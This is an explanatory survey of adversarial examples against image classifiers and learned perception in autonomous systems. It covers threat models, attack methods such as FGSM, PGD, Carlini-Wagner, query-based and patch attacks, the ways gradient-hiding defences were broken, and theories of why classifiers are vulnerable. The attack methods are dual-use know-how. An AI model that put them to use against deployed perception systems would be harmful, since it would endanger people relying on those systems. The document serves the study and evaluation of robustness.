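# Adversarial examples and other robustness failures in AI systems built on learned perception

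## What adversarial examples are and where perception sits in an AI system

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually very slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong even though the correct answer has stayed the same. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) changed the colour values in a photograph of a panda by no more than the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (University of Idaho lecture slides, *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2024). The two pictures look identical to a person.

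Misclassifying an image of a panda harms nobody, but self-driving cars use networks of the same general kind to detect pedestrians, and an error there affects other parts of the car's system.

### From sensor to action

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) divides the work of an autonomous system into perception, which builds and maintains a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses that model to plan and carry out movements. In a typical self-driving car, the camera produces an image, which is a large array of numbers. An object detector, usually a neural network, marks the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals in the image. A tracker links each detected object to its past positions and predicts where it will go next, while a separate component locates the car itself. A fusion step then puts all of this into one set of coordinates.

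The perception system outputs the state estimate, a description of the world that might list every nearby object with its position, size, speed and type. The planner uses the state estimate and the specification (reach this address, hit nobody) to choose a path, which the steering and brakes execute. In this design the planner never receives the image, so if the detector labels a pedestrian as a mailbox, the planner chooses a path that would be sensible if the pedestrian were a mailbox.

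The detector is an example of learned perception, meaning a function fitted to data that turns sensor readings into a description of the world. The simplest form of learned perception is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list, normally with a score for each label. The output of f depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers, which developers don't set by hand. Instead, they collect inputs with their correct labels and define a loss, a number that is small when the correct label gets a high score and large when it does not. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

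*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attacker can use the same gradient method to adjust the image while holding the parameters fixed. The gradient then has one entry per colour value, and small changes in the directions that raise the loss push the classifier towards a mistake. A single step of this kind produced the altered panda image.

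### The formal definition

Let x be an input with correct label y, and let δ (delta) be a perturbation, that is, a list of changes, one for each number in the input. The perturbed input x + δ is an adversarial example within the budget ε (epsilon) if

f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

and if x + δ is still a valid input, with no colour value outside the permitted range. The expression ‖δ‖ₚ is a norm, a way of measuring the size of the whole change with one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value; the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs; the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. Some work drops the budget and looks for the smallest δ that changes the label, which is how *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) states the problem. For an input that the classifier gets right, the two versions agree: it fails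 at budget ε exactly when its smallest successful perturbation has a norm of ε or less.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers usually choose the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255. Each colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, that run from 0 to 255, and they divide these by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can change at once. With 17 possible values for each, there are around 10^3,780 images within the budget of one photograph.

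Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every one of these allowed perturbations. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the result is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. One ordinary network in the study classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0%.

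Requiring a perturbation to have a small norm is a stand-in for requiring that the correct answer stay the same, a condition that is much harder to write down. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) prefers a broader definition, under which any input counts if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, however large the change. The author of a malicious program, for instance, needs to keep the file harmful but not close to its original form. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accepts this but still defends tests with small norms, because a model that fails on small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though a model that withstands them may well fail too.

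### Threat models

A robustness figure means little without a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows, and may change.

Some attackers want the model to give a particular wrong label, while others accept any wrong label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs of different things so that a network labelled them all "ostrich". The permitted changes depend on the application. For example, there may be a limit ε on changes to pixel values, or a limit on how many words a spammer can add. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also use an attack called poisoning, but adversarial examples target a model that has already been trained.

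NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attackers by how much they know about the model. White-box attackers know everything about it, including its parameters. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about its inner workings and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between; they may know the network's design but not its parameters, for example. White-box access is a strong assumption, but it tests a system against the worst attacker it could face.

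Keeping a model's parameters secret offers limited protection. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks, which work without access to the parameters, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model and build adversarial examples against it. These often transfer, meaning they cause errors in the target as well. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) adds that attackers almost never have zero knowledge of their target. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can usually guess what kind of pictures its developers trained it on.

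### Average case and worst case

A network can classify 94.78% of images correctly and still misclassify a slightly altered version of every one of them. This is possible because ordinary test accuracy is an average over inputs as they come, whereas robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every change the budget allows.

Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations, which they had searched for deliberately, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) describes the same contrast with simulated snow, where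 a light snowfall with optimised flakes causes more errors than a heavy random one.

Testing on a few hundred or a few thousand random samples gives a decent estimate of average performance, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes. No such procedure exists for worst-case performance, because the inputs that cause failures may be far too rare for random sampling to find.

It also bears on what one should expect from training. Mądry and colleagues write the standard objective as

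minimise over θ: E[ loss(θ, x, y) ],

where θ stands for the parameters and E for the average over the data. Robustness would call for something else:

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The first formula contains no maximum, so developers who train with it get good average performance but have no particular reason to expect good behaviour in the worst case. The formula does not explain why the worst case is so bad or so close to ordinary inputs.

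### Early history

Biggio and Roli date the field to work on spam filtering in 2004, and call it a misconception that it began with the image classifiers of 2013 and 2014, where many accounts start. NIST identifies theoretical work by Kearns and Li from 1988 as a forerunner. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied a naive Bayes spam filter, which learns from past mail how strongly each word suggests that a message is or isn't spam, then adds up the evidence. In one setting, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When a simulated spammer who knew the filter could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, it missed all 481. A second filter that took the spammer's strategy into account missed 93, but that result depends on having guessed the strategy correctly.

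In 2013 two groups independently began using gradients to craft attacks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first released in 2013) describes attacks on malicious-PDF detectors that counted certain keywords in each file. Removing a keyword tends to corrupt a PDF, so the researchers only added keywords. Against a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. An attacker without access to the detector, who trained a substitute on just 100 files, did only slightly worse. Neural networks seemed much safer at first, partly because the gradient was close to zero in many places and the search stalled. The researchers got the search moving again by adding a term that pulled the altered files towards legitimate ones.

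Szegedy and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name while studying deep networks for images. Their changes to the images were invisible, unlike the extra words a spammer adds to get past a filter, yet they caused errors in networks that included some of the best then available. A fair share of the altered images also caused errors in networks with a different design or trained on entirely different examples, so the fault could not lie in one unlucky training run.

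### Where bad inputs come from

All of these cases involve an attacker, but perception can also receive inputs it handles badly without one, most often because the environment has changed. Mądry and Kolter write in *Adversarial Robustness* that the data a system meets in use differ from the data in its training set. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fish. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, give the more realistic example of stop signs that a car should disregard because they are printed on shirts, displayed on the sides of buses or held upside down by a traffic officer.

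The remaining source is easier to overlook because it is inside the system. When a component scores many options with a trained model and keeps the highest-scoring one, it is maximising a learned function over its inputs, which is very nearly what an attacker does. Salvatore and colleagues ran such a search on image classifiers to study the networks. They started from random noise and followed the gradient that raised the score for "cat" until the network's confidence passed 90%, but the resulting images still looked like noise. A planner that ranks imagined plans by a learned score could similarly find a high-scoring plan that isn't actually good, without anyone intending it. It may even have more room to find such errors than an attacker limited to perturbations of 8/255, because its search need not stay close to a real input.

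### Explicit algorithms

One natural response is to rely less on trained models and more on explicit algorithms. An explicit algorithm is a procedure whose steps people wrote down and can inspect, whereas a trained model is a function fitted to data. Hendrycks and colleagues draw much the same distinction between ordinary software, whose instructions programmers write, and trained models, whose inscrutable weights are produced by an optimiser.

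The distinction applies to components, and a single system can contain both kinds. In a self-driving car, the object detector is normally a neural network, while the lane finder may be a written procedure such as the Hough transform, which looks for straight lines in an image. Jha and colleagues argue that conventional software can also check whether a planned movement is safe. The procedure that trains a model is itself a short, explicit algorithm, but the model it produces is learned. A model still counts as learned if its numbers are easy to read. Anyone could have printed out the word weights of the 2004 spam filter, but those weights came from data, and 20 added words were enough to defeat the filter.

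This raises the questions of why perception errors matter when the system's planner correctly aims to reach the address without hitting anyone, and whether building the system from explicit algorithms would remove those errors. On the second question, Jha and colleagues describe a difficulty for anyone building a safety monitor, which needs a model of the world to judge a plan. If conventional software can build a good enough model, it is unclear why the car needed a neural network in the first place. Otherwise, the monitor also has to rely on learned perception.

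## How adversarial inputs are found

The search for an adversarial example is a short explicit algorithm. On a simple enough classifier, one can carry it out by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier takes images the size of those in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds the products to get a score, then answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain photograph of a cat has a score of 0.5.

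With a budget of ε = 8/255, an attacker can move each input by about 0.031. Moving one input in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by only 0.0003. But if the attacker does this to all the inputs, every contribution has the same sign, and together they come to

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Moving every input the other way lowers the score by the same amount, from 0.5 to −0.46, and the classifier answers "dog".

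Suppose instead that a coin toss decides the direction in which each input moves, with the size of the move unchanged. Most of the contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of their total is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017, about 1/55 of the total from the search. To change the label from cat to dog, the total would have to land about 29 standard deviations from its average, and the probability of that is below 1 in 10^179. An engineer could test a billion noisy copies of the photograph without seeing an error, so passing such a test is almost no evidence that the classifier would withstand a search.

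The gap widens as images get larger, because the effect of the search grows with the number of inputs, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the general form of the first figure (ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs) and proposed it as the main reason adversarial examples exist. They also tested whether training on noisy images helps. A handwritten-digit network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, and two networks trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

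### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single list of weights that links each input to the score. Close to a given image x, however, its loss behaves roughly like a linear function:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The entries of g now do the job of the weights. Each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full permitted size ε, which gives

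x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the altered panda in a single step. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

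For a neural network, the formula is only an approximation, since the gradient changes as the image changes. A direction that raises the loss at the starting point may lower it halfway along.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual remedy is to take many small steps and compute the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made one version of this, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. Each step has the form

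xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π stands for projection, which moves a point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss.)

Under the L∞ norm, projection clips each value to its allowed range. For example, the earlier red value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. Suppose the step size is 2 and the attack's random starting point in the allowed set puts this value at 125. If the gradient at this value is positive, the first step moves it to 127 and the second to 129, which projection cuts back to 128. The other 3,071 values have also moved, so the gradient may now be negative, in which case the next step moves the value down to 126. Under the L2 norm, projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε.

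One run can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even though a better point exists elsewhere. Attackers therefore restart from other random points and count the attack as successful if any run causes an error.

PGD finds more adversarial examples when it takes more steps or restarts more times. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points. On a similar network for MNIST digits, increasing the number of PGD runs from one to twenty lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

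To see whether more restarts would find inputs with a higher loss, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

### Looking for the smallest change

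Minimum-distortion attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, not for any error within a fixed budget. The best-known one comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For a chosen wrong class t, it solves

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f is zero or less exactly when the network answers t. Of the seven versions of f that they compared, one of the best was the gap between the highest raw score of any other class and the raw score of t, cut off at zero once t is ahead.

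The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search keeps the perturbation tiny and never changes the label, and if it is too large, the search changes the label but makes the perturbation larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. This is slow but can produce very small perturbations. In one extreme case, they made a network misclassify large photographs by changing only the last bit of each colour value.

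The output is also more informative than PGD's, because knowing the smallest successful perturbation for every test image lets one estimate robust accuracy at every budget.

### Attacks without the parameters

All of these methods need the gradient, and computing it directly requires the model's parameters. An attacker who can only submit images and read the resulting probabilities can still estimate the gradient. Raising one colour value slightly, then lowering it slightly, and comparing the two outputs gives an estimate of one entry. For a CIFAR-10 image, estimating the full gradient this way takes 6,144 queries. The attacker can use far fewer by shifting all the values at once in a random direction, checking whether the loss went up, and averaging over a modest number of such trials. This estimate is rough, but an attack that takes many steps can still succeed with it. Such reductions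 help explain NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for a typical recent attack.

Other query attacks do not use gradients. Square Attack changes randomly placed square blocks of the image and keeps a change only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, backing up whenever the label becomes correct.

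Transfer from a substitute model requires no queries to the target during the search, but its success rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one small digit classifier and tested them on another with narrower layers, which misclassified 20.3% of them but made no errors on images with larger random noise. When they tested the first classifier on examples made for the narrower one, it misclassified only 6.6%.

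Attacks transfer better when the substitute network resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues' resistant CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under a direct seven-step attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples made for a second network trained in the same way, and 86.0%, barely below its normal level, on examples made for a network with ordinary training. Attackers can also make transfer more likely by requiring the wrong class to win by a wide margin. Carlini and Wagner modified f so that the search continued until the wrong class led by a set amount, and examples made this way on an ordinary network also fooled a defended one.

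The attack that works best on the substitute may not transfer best to the target. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested simpler classifiers on adversarial examples made using a neural network. The classifiers received only summaries of edge directions, computed by a hand-written procedure, rather than the pixels. They lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy, and FGSM reduced the accuracy of every non-neural classifier more than PGD did. The researchers suggest that PGD's many steps exploit quirks of the substitute that the target does not share. However, the non-neural classifiers were already poor, and in cross-validation they correctly classified only 23% to 41% of unaltered images.

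### Universal perturbations and patches

In the linear example, the best perturbation depends only on the weights, so the same one works for every cat. A neural network's gradient differs from image to image, but an attacker can still look for a single perturbation that works on most images:

maximise over δ: E[ loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where E is the average over a collection of images. The search is PGD with the gradient averaged over a batch of images at every step. The result is a universal perturbation. It is usually less effective on any one image than a perturbation made for that image, but the attacker computes it once and can then add it to inputs that nobody has seen yet.

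In a patch attack, the attacker may change only a small region of the image, but may change it completely. In the linear example, a patch of 7 by 7 pixels covers less than 5% of the image and contains 147 input values. If these all start at 0.5, pushing each to 0 or 1 moves the score by 147 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.74, not far below the 0.96 from an invisible change to the entire image. To make a patch that works anywhere, the attacker averages the gradient over many images and over random positions, sizes and angles, which is why patches are a natural choice for printed attacks.

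### Defences that hide the gradient

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the search missed one. Researchers have repeatedly concluded that none existed when the search had failed to find one.

Defensive distillation, an early defense, trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the method made the network's raw scores very large. Scores that large push the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves a gradient attack with no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4%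 of images, which showed that the defense had not removed the adversarial examples.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed without proof to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven depended on hidden gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the threat model each paper had set. On their own, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack.

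Each way of hiding the gradient had its own countermeasure:

- Some defences process the image with a step that has no useful gradient. Rounding colours to a few levels is a simple example, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value as it was. Athalye and colleagues ran the real step forwards, but computed the gradient as if the step had passed the image through unchanged. Since the processed image looks much like the original, the resulting direction is good enough.
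- Other defences transform the image at random, so that a gradient from one run misleads the attacker on the next. Averaging the gradient over many random transformations solves this.
- Some defences run the image through a long loop of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Here the researchers rewrote the problem so that the search covered only images that the loop would leave unchanged.

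One of the two defences that did not hide gradients was the training method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One-step attacks may do better than attacks with many steps. Attacks without access to the parameters may do better than attacks with it. Random sampling may find errors that gradient attacks miss. A larger budget may fail to produce more errors, and an unlimited budget may fail to bring accuracy down to zero. Mądry and colleagues give an example of the last sign. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, even though an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same plain grey. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the five signs do not cover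 every case, particularly among defences that add noise to the network, so a defence that shows none of them may still have a hidden gradient.

### AutoAttack

Until 2020, researchers who proposed a defence normally chose and tuned the attacks against it themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced this with a fixed suite, AutoAttack, whose settings are the same for every model. It combines four attacks:

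- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which compares the raw scores in a way that does not depend on how large they are;
- FAB, a minimum-distortion attack;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Using four different attacks guards against the failure of any single one. The first two differ only in the loss and in whether they aim at particular wrong classes, yet one published network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first and 0% under the second. On MNIST, Square Attack matched or beat the other three on all nine networks, despite having no access to gradients.

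Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on 49 published models without adapting it to any of them. All but one of the models had lower accuracy than their original papers had reported, and 13 were lower by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test, because a new defence may still need to be tested with an attack designed for that defence.

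### Weaknesses found in 2026

Recent work has found a flaw in the loss that PGD normally maximizes. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, but an error requires another class to overtake it. In an example from *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), PGD lowered the correct class to 30%, but the classifier was still right because the remaining probability was spread over many classes and the likeliest of them had only about 20%. Another attack left the correct class at 35% but raised a single wrong class to 57%, so the classifier was wrong even though the loss was lower. Such misses affected 1.5% to 3% of cases in the paper's tests. The 100,000 restarts of Mądry and colleagues couldn't have exposed the problem, because every run tried to maximize the same loss.

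Liu and colleagues built an attack that first lowers the probability of the correct class and then concentrates the remaining probability on one incorrect class. When they used it in AutoAttack in place of the PGD variants, the success rate rose by only 0.41 percentage points on average over eight sets of trained networks. PGD alone does much worse than standard AutoAttack. On one of these networks, 500 steps of PGD caused errors on 48.5% of images, compared with 55.1% for standard AutoAttack.

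The full suite takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes reduce it. Liu and colleagues needed 112 hours on one graphics processor to test a single large model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a reduced version that uses a quarter of the test images, runs 40 steps instead of 100, and leaves out FAB. Its accuracy figures are about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench, so figures from reduced and full runs are not strictly comparable.

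Defences with random components remain harder to measure. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports this problem in methods that use an image generator to clean each input before classifying it. Earlier tests overstated the robustness of these methods because they cleaned each image only once and computed faulty gradients through the random steps.

Even an accurate robustness figure applies only to the perturbation budget tested, so a ranking based on one budget can miss large differences between networks. In a small experiment with one simple design, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks on pictures of clothing, one against perturbations of up to 0.1 and the other up to 0.2. When tested at 0.1, the networks had similar robust accuracy, at 73.0% and 75.3%. At 0.2, the first fell to 8.4% and the second to 68.2%.

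## Why learned classifiers have adversarial examples

An ordinary image network loses almost all its accuracy to perturbations that people can't see. Researchers have offered explanations since 2013, but Salvatore and colleagues observe that they still don't agree on one. Some blame the way networks respond to small changes, while others blame the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the patterns in the training data, or the limits of learning algorithms. An explicitly written algorithm might avoid the problem if it comes from fitting a function to data, but not if it comes from having thousands of inputs.

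### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near each image, so thousands of tiny changes add up. In the cat-and-dog calculation, such changes shifted a score of 0.5 by 0.96. An attacker often needs only one gradient step, as this explanation implies. But Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks with many steps work better. If near-linearity were the full explanation, recomputing the gradient would gain little, so the curvature of the loss must matter as well.

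A linear classifier with thousands of inputs isn't always fragile, either. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task with images the size of those in CIFAR-10 that are either all black or all white. Every value is −1 for black or +1 for white, plus random noise of up to 0.1. A linear classifier can add up the values and check the sign, and an attacker would have to move every value by at least 0.9 to change its answer. With weights of 0.01, as in the cat-and-dog example, a white image scores about 30.7, and a budget of 8/255 lowers that by only 0.96. The cat scored just 0.5 because most of its contributions cancelled out. The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces a classifier that depends on so many weak signals.

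Nakkiran also trained a neural network on 10,000 of these images, with about 10% of them labelled wrongly. Once the network fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per value flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fully trained network was probably fragile because it could only fit scattered wrong labels if its output changed very steeply between neighbouring images. So on this task the linear rule is robust and the fully trained non-linear network isn't, the opposite of what the linear account would suggest.

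### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for a cause that does not depend on the type of classifier. In their task, a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, so the correct answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

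They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that projects each step back onto the sphere, so that the correct answer could not change, and found errors. Although these errors were too rare to show up in 20 million samples, the nearest one was on average only 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

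To see how this can happen, suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and that the errors form a cap around the north pole. This arrangement keeps them as far as possible from the other points. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the cap starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, and most points are far from it. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, so almost the whole surface lies near the equator. A cap that contains 1% of the surface has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, and a typical point need only move about that far to land in it. In general,

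average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where p is the accuracy, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share p of a bell curve below it (2.33 for 99%). Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, to about 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues checked the bound on 60 networks of three designs, trained on different amounts of data. The measured distances were always close to the maximum the bound allows. On this task, a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

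The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one of the three designs achieved this. It computes a weighted sum of 500 squares, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², where z is a rotated copy of the input, and outputs "outer" if the sum is above 1. It is always right if every weight lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 weights were in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples. After training on one million, 325 of the weights were outside it. The network still made no errors on 20 million random points, because a random point's length is spread over all the directions and the effects of the bad weights average out. An attacker can cause an error by choosing a point whose length is concentrated in a direction with a bad weight.

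The researchers also started this network with 500 correct weights and trained it further. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Training had made the network more confident on typical points but worsened its worst-case performance.

A written rule that measures a point's distance from the centre and answers "outer" above 1.15 always solves the two-spheres task, without any training data. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new point the label of the closest stored example, is also a short written procedure, but it fails on this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) explains that two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner sphere are only about 1.64 apart, so the procedure labels outer points "inner". The paper's own method works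 by linking every pair of points closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41, which joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated.

### From spheres to photographs

Some theorems imply that adversarial examples are unavoidable for images, even for a perfect classifier, if each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. For each class in three image collections, they estimated what fraction of this space a box holding all its images would fill. The fraction was about e^(−λn), where n is the number of input values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes occupy a tiny part of the space. The estimates are rough, because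 the researchers had to add tens of thousands of rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies to have enough images.

With λ = 0.80, the best-known of these theorems guarantees adversarial examples only if the attacker can change each value by about half its full range. The attacks in the study needed a mean squared change of only about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, or changes of about 1% to 0.1% of the range. The theorem therefore does not guarantee adversarial examples at the perturbation sizes that matter in practice.

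Networks were still easier to fool at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same images at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As resolution rose, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution fell about sixfold on photographs of food and more than twentyfold on a collection of AI-generated pictures. On the food photographs, the typical change per colour value fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 steps out of 255.

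Increasing the image resolution from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 multiplies the number of input values by 39. The mean squared change needed per value would have stayed the same if the extra values had not helped the attacker, and would have fallen 39-fold if the perturbation had kept the same total length (L2 norm). The results lie between these two cases, with the total length rising from about 2.0 to 5.2 on the food photographs. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

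### Predictive but brittle features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice. These patterns do predict the correct label, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Training a network for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over other patterns that predict "cat" equally well.

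For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has done the most damage the budget allows:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs but not on adversarially perturbed ones. If networks rely on such features, an adversarial perturbation towards "cat" should contain real evidence for "cat", and a new network should be able to learn from that evidence alone.

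Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on images that look mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. A person would see, for example, a normal photograph of a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

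In a stricter version, the wrong label depended on the true class, so that every dog image might be labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible dogs would then call real dogs in the test images frogs. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

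This explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter set of mislabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from that set.

A reverse experiment gave weaker support. The researchers rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on adversarial examples. A network given ordinary training on the rebuilt images was somewhat robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network had 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. The team's tests suggest that the new network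 had learned brittle patterns even from the rebuilt images.

### Adversarial examples that are plain bugs

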